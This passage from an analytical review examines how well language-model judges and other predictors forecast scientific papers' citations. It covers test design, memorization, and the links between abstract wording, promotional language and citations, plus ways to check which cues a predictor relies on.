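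The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards. It started far below 50% probably because its answers depended mostly on position, not because it picked the wrong paper nearly every time. Some of the 57-point gain therefore probably came from learning to ignore the order.

The strict score also understates ordinary accuracy. If $S$ is the share of pairs a model gets right in both orders, and every other pair is either wrong twice or right once, then its accuracy over single questions lies between

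$$S \quad\text{and}\quad S + \frac{1 - S}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}.$$

A judge with a strict score of 82.7%, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, could have an ordinary pairwise accuracy anywhere from 82.7% to 91.4%. A regression model like NAIP scores each paper separately, so order makes no difference and its strict and ordinary accuracy are the same. Comparing the judge's strict score with such a model's ordinary pairwise accuracy can therefore understate how well the judge performs relative to the model.

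The table gives strict scores for the two largest trained judges and their untrained versions. The main test has 1,000 pairs, the 2025 test has 904, and the last column covers 160 pairs from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server that supplied no training data.

| Model | Main test | Papers from 2025 | bioRxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 69.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% |
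| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 63.5% | 59.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained | 81.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% |

Tong and colleagues stress that the 30B judge beats every general-purpose model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. The margin over GPT-5.4 is 1.1 percentage points (11 pairs in 1,000), and each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the two are effectively tied. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the judge did better in mathematics and physics. An open 30-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-5.4 is still useful to anyone who needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

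On bioRxiv, training raised the 30B model's score by only 5.6 points, or nine pairs. The 83% isn't a reliable guide for a builder working outside the fields in the training data.

### Why wide gaps make a test easier

The pairs in the main test differ by at least 32 citations and a factor of two, which makes them easier than typical pairs. To see how much the gap matters, suppose a predictor's score for each paper equals the true value of $\ln(1 + C)$ plus a random normal error with standard deviation $s$. It ranks two papers correctly with probability

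$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in $\ln(1+C)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Taking $s = 0.79$, the size of NAIP's error, gives the following:

| Ratio of (1 + citations) | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% |
| 1.43 | 63% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 10 | 98% |

Real errors are less tidy, but the same predictor can still look mediocre or excellent depending on which pairs the tester keeps. The bioRxiv result is therefore worse than it first appears, because the papers in each pair had to differ in citations by at least a factor of four. The 30B judge scored 88.5% when Tong and colleagues had it predict peer-review ratings at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They drew those pairs from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions, and the median difference was 6.1 points on a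 ten-point scale, which is wide enough that an editor would seldom need help.

Discarding pairs with similar citation counts removes some of the luck from the labels, but the accuracy then applies only to pairs with a clear winner. When one model writes eight ideas for the same prompt, there may be no clear winner, and in that case the top rows of the table are the better guide. Testers could report accuracy separately for narrow, medium and wide citation gaps.

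### Has the model read about the paper already?

A language model's pretraining data may include the test papers, later papers that cite them, and blog posts about them. For example, Zhao and colleagues' dataset contains the 2021 paper that introduced LoRA, which has 4,421 citations and the highest possible label. Llama-3's training data runs to early 2023, and so many researchers had adopted LoRA by then that the name almost certainly appears in the data many times. The model could therefore rate the abstract highly without evaluating its content. A predictor that works this way would look accurate on old papers but fail on new ones.

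*LLM4Impact* argues that memorization is not a problem in its benchmark because language models that had not been fine-tuned made the largest errors, and so could not recall citation counts. This is weak evidence, because a model may be unable to state that a paper has 300 citations and still represent a famous title differently from an obscure one. Fine-tuning could teach it to use that difference. All the benchmark's papers date from 2020 or earlier, before the language models were released, so the benchmark cannot show whether memorization is a problem.

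When Hull and Bihlo replaced the pretrained weights of Llama-3.2-1B with random ones, the correlation between its predictions and citation rates fell by 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the amount of training data. Pretraining helps, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it does so by teaching the model English, medicine, or which articles became famous.

The better check is to test on papers that appeared after the language model's release. Hull and Bihlo did this with Bloom-560m, released in 2022, by training it on articles from before 2023 and testing it on later ones. The correlation began at 0.713, close to the 0.721 it had reached on a random test set, which suggests that this model's accuracy didn't depend on having memorized articles. It fell to 0.631 after the first month and 0.511 by 2025. Changing research topics may explain part of the decline, but the newest articles also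 have only a few months of citations, which makes their citation rates noisy. Bloom-560m was the smallest model in the study, and small models memorize less. Hull and Bihlo didn't run this test on the 14-billion-parameter model behind the headline figure.

Zhao and colleagues applied their model to journal articles from 2024, after Llama-3's training data ends. The top 5% of articles by predicted impact averaged 0.832 in top-quartile journals and 0.676 in bottom-quartile ones. The model had therefore not simply memorized which articles were good, but this test compared its predictions with the journals' standing rather than the articles' own citations.

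Tong and colleagues' test on 2025 papers is the most informative. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so the data used to build its versions can't include those papers. Training still raised their scores by 15 to 43 points, and that gain can't come from memory of the test papers. The Qwen3 versions they tested came out in the summer of 2025, so for those Tong and colleagues looked separately at papers from September to December. The trained 30B model scored 81.4% on them, against 83.4% on papers from January to July. With only 194 pairs in the later group, a two-point difference is well within sampling error.

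On the main test, the trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-30B score almost the same, at 81.5% and 82.7%, but on papers from 2025 they are nine points apart. In computer science, the older model's score drops from 82.7% to 70.7%, while the newer model's rises slightly. Memorization of individual papers could explain some of this, but Qwen3 kept most of its accuracy on papers that can't have been in its training data. More likely, its training data covered the topics that were popular in 2025, and these stayed popular for the rest of the year. If so, the judge's accuracy depends on fairly recent knowledge of what researchers are excited about, and builders would need to replace the underlying model regularly.

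Late-2025 papers also had little time to collect citations. Tong and colleagues took the counts in July 2026, so in computer science and physics the more-cited paper in a December pair had at least 32 citations after about seven months. Success on this test depends on recognising papers that are cited heavily within months, which may be a different skill from recognising papers that are still cited years later.

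### The cue behind a correct answer

A predictor can pass all of these tests without responding to the quality of the research. Suppose that in a test set, the paper with the more important result is always cited more, and it also has the more confident abstract in 80% of pairs. A predictor that responds only to confident phrasing would score 80%, and so would one that bases its predictions directly on importance but gets one pair in five wrong. The two would behave quite differently if someone rewrote the abstracts.

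Testing on new fields does not separate them either. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on computer science pairs alone, it scored 81.8% across all fields, as good as the version trained on everything. They interpret such transfer as evidence of "generalizable scientific judgement". But physicists and computer scientists share habits of writing as well as standards of importance. Both announce a first result as a first, and both can tell a broad claim from a narrow one. A model that had learned only those habits would carry them from one field to the other just as easily. (Qwen3-30B transferred less well, scoring 76.4% after the same restricted training, against 82.7% with all fields.)

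The judge's written reasoning may not show why it chose one paper over another, because the reward didn't depend on whether the stated reason determined the answer. In one published example, the judge correctly favours a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training data, and explains that algorithms stay useful for longer. That reason is sensible, but a model could write the same explanation after choosing the abstract that sounded more important.

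## Wording and citations in published papers

A predictor learns to reward a kind of wording only if papers that use it tend to get more citations in the training data. Researchers have looked for such links for decades and found many, but most are small, and several change direction between fields or journals.

### Abstract length

In the largest study, Sienkiewicz and Altmann (2016), in *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers*, took 4.3 million papers from 1995–2004 and their citation counts at the end of 2014. They related eleven features of titles and abstracts, and the number of authors, to citations separately in each of more than 1,500 journals. They used quantile regression, which fits the line

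$$\ln(1+c) = \alpha(\tau) + \beta(\tau)\,X$$

so that a share $\tau$ of the papers falls below it. Here $c$ is the citation count and $X$ is the feature, measured in standard deviations. With $\tau = 0.5$ the line follows the typical paper, and with $\tau = 0.98$ it follows the most-cited papers at each value of $X$. A slope of $\beta$ multiplies citations by $e^{\beta}$ for each standard deviation. For title length in *The Lancet*, the slope for typical papers is 0.33, so a title one standard deviation longer goes with almost 40% more citations. In *Nature* the gain is under 4%.

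The table shows the share of journals in which papers with more of a feature tend to have more citations. A feature unrelated to citations would have a share of about 50%.

| Feature | Least-cited papers | Typical papers | Most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the abstract | 96.5% | 96.7% | 83.4% |
| Number of authors | 93.4% | 92.5% | 61.6% |
| Variety of vocabulary in the abstract | 71.3% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
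| Long words and sentences in the abstract | 62.9% | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Pleasantness of the abstract's words | 42.0% | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| Characters in the title | 71.4% | 56.2% | 27.7% |

Abstract length has the most consistent link with citations, though not a strong one. Sienkiewicz and Altmann call the effects weak. They tested one feature at a time, so the number of authors may explain some of the link with length. Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review reports rank correlations between abstract length and citations of only 0.12 to 0.15 in biology, chemistry and the social sciences.

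The same review describes an apparently opposite result. Letchford, Preis and Moat (2016) studied 300,000 highly cited papers, 30,000 from each year between 1999 and 2008, and found that those with shorter abstracts had more citations. They attribute this to some prestigious journals limiting the length of abstracts, as *Science* does to 125 words. Suppose one journal allows 125 words and its papers average 100 citations, while another allows 250 words and its papers average 20. Papers with longer abstracts could be cited slightly more within each journal, but papers with shorter abstracts would still be cited far more in the combined data.

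Sienkiewicz and Altmann fitted each journal separately, so differences between journals' word limits can't explain their result. Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015), in *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, likewise compared each abstract with the typical abstract in the same journal. For half of the common writing tips they tested, including the advice to be brief and clear, papers whose abstracts followed the tip received significantly fewer citations.

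Comparisons within a journal can be skewed by very short items. Kousha and Thelwall point out that a minority of items, such as corrections and short comments, have only a sentence or two of summary and presumably get few citations. These could produce a positive link between abstract length and citations even if length made no difference among full research papers. Looking only at the $\tau = 0.98$ line doesn't remove the problem, because even the most-cited corrections probably have few citations. A better check would be to drop every abstract below, say, 75 words and refit the slopes.

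When a predictor is trained on many journals at once, its training data contain both patterns. A short abstract can be a sign of a prestigious journal or of a minor note, and the predictor has to distinguish the two using the rest of the text.

### Difficult language

Papers with harder-to-read abstracts tend to have more citations, though there are exceptions. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 264,156 articles from five American universities that found this link (Gazni, 2011), and another of 3,229 articles in *Economics Letters* that found the reverse.

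Lu, Bu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Linguistic Complexity and Scientific Impact*, found no practically important link between linguistic complexity and citations. They computed 12 measures of complexity for the full texts of 36,400 biology and 1,797 psychology articles, then compared the most-cited 1%, the next 9% and the rest. In biology most measures differed significantly between groups, but in a sample that large even trivial differences pass a significance test. Almost all the articles came from one journal, *PLoS One*. The result may not hold for abstracts, which authors write partly to attract readers.

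Title features are even less consistently linked to citations. In Kousha and Thelwall's review, colons were more common in the most-cited papers from three medical journals, but the opposite was true in two larger biomedical samples. Among roughly 2 million computer science papers, titles ending in a question mark were associated with 16% more citations.

### Promotional words

Stavrova and colleagues examined how promotional wording relates to citations in 136,615 abstracts published in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* between 1991 and 2023. In a regression without controls, each extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two words in an average abstract, was associated with 14% more citations a year. The figure fell to 9% after controlling for journal, year, field, abstract length, number of authors, spread of institutions and overall positivity of the text.

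Promotional words are a weak predictor of how often any single paper is cited. On their own they account for about 1.5% of the variation in yearly citations (Nagelkerke's R²), compared with 44% for the model with all the controls. In that model, papers in *Nature* and *Science* get about three times as many citations as papers in *PNAS*. Stavrova and colleagues give the example of an average paper cited 15 times a year for 16 years, and use the 14% figure to calculate that two more promotional words would add 33.6 citations. With the controls, the increase would be about 22. Both estimates are valid only if the words cause the citations.

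They also counted how often people opened the papers' records in the Web of Science database and mentioned the papers online. With the same controls, an extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 14 to 16% more views, 4% more mentions on Twitter and 5% more online mentions overall.

Women gained no more from promotional language than men, and in some analyses they gained less. Abstracts with a female first author had 6% less of it than those with a male first author, and the last author's gender made no difference. Stavrova and colleagues ran 12 models for each author position, covering six outcomes with and without controls. Promotional language was associated with a wider gap between men and women in three of the 12 models for first authors and seven of the 12 for last authors. It was never associated with fewer citations for women. Female and male first authors differ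 in usage by 0.055 percentage points. At 9% more citations per point, this would lower a text-only predictor's estimates for women's papers by only about half a percent.

These results come from three of the most selective journals in science and may not hold elsewhere. Stavrova and colleagues mention two earlier studies that linked positive words in titles and abstracts to more citations, except in clinical journals with an impact factor below ten, meaning that their recent papers average fewer than about ten citations each. Most clinical journals are in this group. Sienkiewicz and Altmann found a similar pattern with a different word list. In clinical medicine, papers with more pleasant words in the abstract had fewer citations in every journal, while in the physical sciences the link was mostly positive. But their list rates words by how ordinary readers feel about them, so a paper about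 cancer counts as unpleasant whatever its tone.

The dictionary of promotional words has a similar problem, because it includes "significant", "first", "robust", "largest", "efficient" and "reproducible" as well as "groundbreaking" and "incredible". A simple count would treat "statistically significant" as promotion, and also "the first measurement of", which might be a plain fact. Part of the link between promotion and citations could therefore reflect what the papers found.

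The link between promotional words and citations has also been weakening. In Stavrova and colleagues' data, the citation ratio for an extra percentage point of promotional words shrinks by about 0.4% with each publication year. At that rate, a 9% advantage would almost disappear in twenty years. Some of this decline may be because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. But Gerardy, Kervyn and Verardi's *From Joy to Fear in Scientific Titles* cites a similar decline for positive words (Wu and colleagues, 2024), and Stavrova and colleagues suggest that readers may have got used to such language. The association between promotional words and online mentions grew stronger over the same period.

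### Promotion in grant proposals

Grant proposals are closer than published papers to what an idea generator writes, because they describe work that hasn't been done yet. For *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng and colleagues obtained both funded and rejected proposals: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from one university to two US government agencies. At the foundation, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controls that included the applicant's record. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* reports a similar association in more than 11,000 biomedical applications and calls for causal analyses to explain it.

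Peng and colleagues scored a proposal as more innovative when its reference list paired journals that earlier papers had rarely cited together. One more promotional word per hundred was associated with a score 1.4 points higher, which is 17.5% of the median score. They conclude that promotional language can help communicate the merits of new ideas.

Another of their results makes this harder to accept as an account of funding. Innovativeness itself had no significant relationship with whether the foundation funded a proposal. So the words can't have gone with funding just because they marked the more innovative proposals. They may have swayed the reviewers, or they may have gone with some other strength, such as a more experienced team. (Reviewers may also see kinds of novelty that pairs of journals don't capture.)

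The study's evidence on later impact is indirect too. Peng and colleagues used the impact factors of the journals that published the resulting papers, because many of the papers were too recent to have collected citations. They also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and measured the change with a language model trained to rate sentiment. Replacing every promotional word made the text less positive in about 90% of the US proposals. No human reviewer read the edited versions, so we don't know whether the edits would have changed a funding decision.

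The effect of promotional wording may also depend on how novel the paper is. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared promotional sentences in the introductions of 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with the reviewers' comments on novelty. Stronger promotion went with more favourable comments for highly novel papers, but with more disagreement among reviewers for moderately novel ones. If citations behave the same way, a predictor can't weigh wording separately from substance and would need some understanding of the research. The study covered only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how reviewers respond to hype in papers they reject.

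### Popular topics and fashionable keywords

Keywords raise a different problem because they usually name the research topic. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study of 746 marketing and information systems articles (Hu and colleagues, 2020) in which keyword popularity predicted high citation counts better than the authors' records or the journal's standing did. Among 5,875 education articles, those that repeated their keywords more in the abstract also had more citations. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that repetition may reflect a narrower focus or emphasis on a key message.

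Suppose two groups study how to count seals in aerial photographs. One adapts a large pretrained vision model, and its abstract mentions "foundation models". The keyword describes the research. More people work on foundation models than on seals, so the paper has more potential readers, and a predictor should give it a higher citation estimate. The other group uses an older method and ends its abstract with "and discuss implications for foundation models", though the paper has only a sentence on the subject. Here the keyword is a surface feature, because deleting it would not change the research.

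The studies of keyword popularity can't separate these cases because they count the terms a paper uses without checking whether the work is about them. A predictor trained on published papers has a similar problem. If most papers that mention foundation models also use them, the training data contain few examples from which the predictor could learn to discount mentions in papers that don't.

An added keyword might bring in real citations, because researchers find papers by searching for terms. But a researcher who opens the seal paper looking for foundation models will find little to cite. To measure this effect, someone would have to compare similar papers with and without the added term, after reading them to check their topics.

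### Why these links don't establish cause

If authors with stronger results write more confidently, a fairly small difference in substance could produce Stavrova and colleagues' adjusted figure. Suppose an important result doubles a paper's citations, and that 20% of abstracts with one promotional word and 31% of those with three report such a result. The second group would then average $1.31/1.20 \approx 1.09$ times as many citations, even if readers ignored the promotional words. The study doesn't control for the importance of the result, and Stavrova and colleagues leave open whether promotional language reflects the quality of the work or is just a way to get attention.

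Journals also choose papers partly on presentation. If editors prefer confident abstracts, confident wording will be more common in widely read journals, and publication in those journals itself brings citations. Comparing papers within a journal removes this bias but can introduce one in the other direction. A paper with a modest abstract may have needed a stronger result to get into *Nature* than one with a more exciting abstract. Among accepted papers, modest wording would then go with better research, which could hide part of a real effect of promotional wording. The 9% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of the wording.

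Randomization avoids both problems. In the trial mentioned earlier, Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read cancer-trial abstracts with or without spin. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the versions with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, but their interest in reading the full text was 0.77 points higher (0.08 to 1.47).

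In Boutron and colleagues' experiment, the wording did cause the difference in judgement. Predictors are also trained on this kind of wording. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in the conclusions of 48% of 93 abstracts. But nobody in the experiment cited anything, and the versions with and without spin differed by more than a couple of promotional adjectives.

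The extra interest in the full text suggests that wording could increase citations by getting a paper noticed. Stavrova and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, because promotional words are more strongly associated with views than with citations. The lower rating for rigour could have the opposite effect, because a reader drawn in by the abstract might find the paper unconvincing and cite something else. A causal effect of wording on citations is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

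### Polished writing after ChatGPT

Polished writing used to take skill and time, so it could be a rough sign of careful work. With language models, it takes much less of both. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether polished writing still goes with quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. They identified abstracts probably written with AI help by comparing word frequencies with those in older human abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They measured complexity by sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

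Among abstracts without signs of AI help, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication on all three servers, but among AI-assisted abstracts it was associated with a lower chance. Promotional language showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern for complexity in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference. The AI-assisted abstracts were also more complex on average.

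The study doesn't show that AI assistance makes research worse. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors chose whether to use it, and that their detector almost certainly misses people who heavily edit the model's text. The most complex abstracts in the assisted group may be those whose authors edited least, and who perhaps also took less care over the research. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) argues from 69,209 health informatics articles that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. That is compatible with Kusumegi and colleagues' result, which concerns how complexity relates to success within each group. AI-assisted papers could be as good on average as other papers, even if polished writing no longer helps readers identify the good ones.

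For a predictor trained on older papers, the change means that a cue it learned correctly can become misleading. Let $b$ be the increase in log citations that goes with one unit of polish in human-written abstracts. Suppose the link is equally strong but negative in AI-assisted ones, which make up a share $s$ of new papers. The average slope is then

$$(1-s)\,b - s\,b = (1-2s)\,b.$$

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers contained text modified by language models by September 2024. With $s = 0.22$, the slope falls to 56% of its old value, and at $s = 0.5$ it reaches zero. The old predictor would still add the full $b$. It would also tend to overrate AI-assisted papers as a group, because they are more polished on average. An idea generator is the extreme case, because a language model writes all of its output.

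This calculation assumes that citations follow the same pattern as publication and reviewers' scores, which Kusumegi and colleagues did not test. The size of the reversal is also hypothetical, and newer language models may have changed the actual size.

Retraining on recent papers would help, but citations take years to accumulate. The papers in *LLM4Impact* stop at 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and a paper from 2024 won't have a five-year citation count until 2029. Tong and colleagues' matched pairs include papers from 2024, so their judge was trained on some AI-assisted writing, along with many more older abstracts. Meanwhile, a builder can take a predictor trained on papers from before 2023 and check its errors on later ones. If it overestimates citations for the most polished new abstracts but not for the most polished old ones, the link it learned between polish and citations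 has weakened.

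## Finding the cues a trained predictor uses

Several checks can help a builder find out whether a predictor's scores depend on the research or on its wording. The easier ones compare scores across different papers, so they can provide evidence but not settle the question. An edit test is more direct because it scores the same research in two wordings.

### A baseline from surface features

An easy start is to train a second model that gets almost no information about the research. The builder counts the words in each abstract ($L$), the promotional words ($H$) and the fashionable keywords ($K$), and fits

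$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1 L + b_2 H + b_3 K$$

to the same citation labels. Suppose this baseline ranks 60% of matched pairs correctly and the full predictor ranks 80%. Crude surface features could then supply up to 10 of the predictor's 30 points above chance. The other 20 come from something the counts miss, which may be the research but may also be subtler wording.

The builder can also fit the three counts to the predictor's scores instead of to real citations. If the counts explain most of the variation in the scores, the predictor probably adds little to them. A weak fit doesn't rule out that the predictor rewards boasting, since an abstract can be boastful without using any word on a list. Keywords also usually name the topic, so it is worth running the baseline with and without them.

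On length and promotional words alone, such a baseline would probably be poor, since both have only weak links with citations.

*AI-Driven Prediction of Scholarly Article Influence* (2025) presents AI-CITE, a system that combines embeddings of titles and abstracts with information about the authors. On articles from a single journal, embeddings predicted citations substantially better than bag-of-words features and simple bibliometric heuristics did. This improvement doesn't show that the predictor relies more on the research. A bag of words contains every topic word in the abstract, so it isn't a baseline limited to surface features, and an embedding can also capture tone better than word counts can.

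### Exact weights for words

Attribution methods divide a predictor's score among the words of the text. For one simple kind of predictor the division is exact. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, represent each word by a fixed list of numbers $v_j$, average the lists over the $N$ words of an abstract, and feed the average into a logistic regression:

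$$\lambda(A) = \beta_0 + \beta^{\top}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\right), \qquad \text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(A)}}.$$

The score estimates the probability that the paper is highly cited. The logit $\lambda$ can be any number, and a higher logit always gives a higher score.

Their method, SMER, treats a single word as a one-word abstract and computes its logit with the same formula, $\lambda(w) = \beta_0 + \beta^{\top} v_w$. Because the model only averages and then applies a linear function, the logit of the whole abstract is the average of its words' logits:

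$$\lambda(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda(w_j).$$

From this, a builder can work out the effect of an edit without running the model. Adding a word $w$ changes the logit by

$$\frac{\lambda(w) - \lambda(A)}{N+1},$$

so a word raises the score only if its own logit is above the abstract's current average. The same word can improve a weak abstract and harm a strong one. In a 180-word abstract with a logit of −1, adding one word with a logit of 2 raises the score from 0.269 to only 0.272. Replacing 20 average words with words like that raises it to 0.339.

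The formula also shows the predictor's weaknesses. Word order doesn't affect the score, and neither does length alone, since writing the abstract out twice leaves the average unchanged. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no abstract can score higher than the single best word on its own. A generator that maximized this score without restraint would repeat that word.

*How AI Identifies Words That Predict Higher Citation Rates of Research Articles*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, summarizes a study by Dvořáčková and colleagues that used CORD-19, a collection of papers relevant to the virus that causes COVID-19. Trained on articles from one period and tested on later ones, their model reached an AUC of about 0.77, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen paper with above-average citations higher than a below-average one about 77% of the time. The highest-rated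 terms included "omicron", "remdesivir" and "molnupiravir", the names of a virus variant and two drugs. The team also removed the words that each explanation method ranked as most important and measured how quickly performance fell. It fell faster with SMER's words than with those chosen by LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that approximate a model's behaviour.

These top words name topics rather than promote the work, which is some evidence that topic matters more than hype in this model, at least among the top words. But the model gives "remdesivir" the same weight in a trial of the drug as in a paper that mentions it once in passing, so its design rewards adding keywords.

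The word lists come from Word2vec, which gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so the model can score a term that none of its labelled papers contained. This is useful when a new drug appears, but a newly fashionable word can also get a high score before anyone knows whether papers on it will be cited.

The "perfect fidelity" in the title means that the weights show exactly how the model calculates a score. They don't show whether "remdesivir" is associated with citations because the trials were important or because thousands of people were writing about the drug. Researchers at Prague University of Economics and Business similarly warn that a more "packed" abstract does not indicate a better study.

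### Saliency maps and Shapley values

In a large language model the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so no fixed weight exists. Gradient saliency asks instead how much the score would change if the numbers representing one token changed slightly. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\delta_i$ is a small change to it, then

$$\hat y(e+\delta) \approx \hat y(e) + \sum_i \delta_i^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial e_i}.$$

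The predictor's score is locally sensitive to tokens with large gradients. Software can colour each word by the size and direction of the effect.

Hull and Bihlo computed token attributions for ForeCite, their predictor of citation rates from whole articles. Tokens in the title and abstract had the highest attributions on average, and those in the body text had very low ones. Phrases such as "In this article we..." lowered the predicted citation rate, while "additionally" and "moreover" often raised it, though less strongly. Author names had a consistent effect only for the most prominent authors. Deleting "In this article we" wouldn't change the research, so the model appears to respond to at least one surface feature.

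Hull and Bihlo also retrained a one-billion-parameter version without titles, and its correlation with real citation rates fell only from 0.787 to 0.782. Without abstracts, it fell to 0.777. This doesn't conflict with the saliency result, because saliency shows what the finished model uses, while retraining shows whether a model can get the same information elsewhere. An article's body repeats most of what its abstract contains.

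Hull and Bihlo take the small drop as a hopeful sign that models can use the research itself. That seems premature, because introductions and conclusions contain promotional wording too. A predictor given only the title and abstract also has no body text to use instead.

Saliency has other limits:

- The gradient describes a tiny change in a token's numbers, but replacing "novel" with "new" is a jump to a different point, where the approximation may fail.
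- If an abstract contains five promotional words and the score has levelled off after three, each word can have a gradient near zero even though removing all five would lower the score a great deal.
- A strong response to "unprecedented" doesn't show why the model learned it.

A saliency map is most useful for suggesting what to edit. The phrase "In this article we" is an obvious candidate because it is easy to delete from a thousand abstracts and score them again without it.

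AI-CITE comes with SHAP explanations, which are meant to show editors and reviewers the parts of the input that most influenced a prediction. An input's SHAP value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time. Suppose only two words in a text affect the score. "Accuracy" alone adds 0.1, "unprecedented" alone adds nothing, and the two together add 0.3. "Unprecedented" then adds 0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.1. The value for "accuracy" is 0.2, and the two values sum to 0.3.

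Unlike a gradient, SHAP accounts for the whole score, but its values still don't measure the effects of edits. In this example, deleting "unprecedented" from the full text would lower the score by 0.2, twice the word's SHAP value. SHAP also requires scoring texts with many words missing, and a model trained on complete abstracts may respond oddly to them.

### Matched papers

Another approach is to test whether the predictor still works on pairs of papers that are alike in some respect. If it depends on recognizing famous authors, for instance, its advantage should disappear when both papers are by the same author.

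Tong and colleagues built two such tests for their judge model. One has 541 pairs of computer science papers, with both papers in a pair linked to the same faculty member, from the same quarter, and sharing their first two arXiv subcategories. The other has 245 pairs on similar topics, where the embeddings of the papers' titles and abstracts have a similarity of at least 0.70 (1 means they point in the same direction). Training the two Qwen3 models on citations improved their accuracy on these sets by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judges had learned something beyond author reputation and broad topic.

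The topic matching is fairly loose, with a median similarity of 0.749. More importantly, neither set holds wording fixed. Matching by faculty member may remove some differences in style, but a professor's papers often have different first authors, who presumably do much of the writing.

The same pairs could be used to test the effect of wording with little extra work. Someone could count the promotional words in each abstract, then compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where the more-cited paper has more of them with its accuracy on pairs where that paper has fewer. If accuracy were 90% in the first group and 70% in the second, the judge would probably be responding to promotional language or to something correlated with it. Matching the pairs on length and readability would narrow the possibilities.

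### Success on other measures

Tong and colleagues also tested whether a judge trained on citations could predict other forms of success. Citation training raised their 30-billion-parameter judge's score from 78.1% to 86.3% on 599 pairs ranked by Altmetric attention score, a weighted count of mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. On 611 pairs of ICLR submissions ranked by peer-review ratings, it raised the score from 76.8% to 88.5%.

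The judge may have learned to recognize worthwhile research in general, which citations, reviewers' opinions and online attention all reflect to some degree. Tong and colleagues favour this interpretation. Alternatively, the judge may detect what attracts notice. A fashionable topic and an exciting abstract could bring citations and online mentions, and might please reviewers too.

The attention scores don't help much in deciding between them. Altmetric measures attention and doesn't claim to measure quality, and Stavrova and colleagues found that papers with more promotional words tend to get more online mentions as well as more citations. Papers with many more mentions probably also tend to have more citations. If so, a predictor can do well on the attention scores just by predicting citations.

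The review scores are better evidence for the first reading, since reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper and assess its soundness. But the pairs are easy to judge, partly because they come from the extremes of the ratings. Tong and colleagues also first dropped the half of each year's papers with the least confident reviewers and the half with the most disagreement. They then paired papers at random across the upper and lower halves of the ratings, so a pair could also differ in topic. A submission that reviewers confidently agree is terrible may be recognizable as such from its abstract.

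*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) offers evidence on whether bold wording alone could explain the result. In its method, language models with different writing personas produce alternative abstracts for the same methods and results. Another model compares these versions to build a scale of rhetorical strength on which real abstracts can be placed. According to one of the paper's sample abstracts, which describes the project itself, rhetorical strength in 8,485 ICLR submissions predicted citations and media attention but did not correlate with reviewers' scores. If so, a judge that responded only to bold rhetoric should do no better than chance on the ICLR pairs. The 88.5% must then come largely from something else, such as topic, technical detail or the results themselves, though rhetoric could still contribute to the citation predictions.

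### Comparison with expert judgement

If experts and a model rate the same papers, a builder can check whether the model's ratings depend more on style than the experts' do. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, made this comparison for 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment. ChatGPT rated the articles' research quality from their titles and abstracts, using the assessors' official instructions. It was not trained or asked to forecast citations.

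Kousha and Thelwall averaged each article's scores from three versions of ChatGPT, then correlated the averages with measures such as abstract length and the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so they gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. They had individual scores for 3,000 articles in health and life sciences, but these are Thelwall's own estimates.

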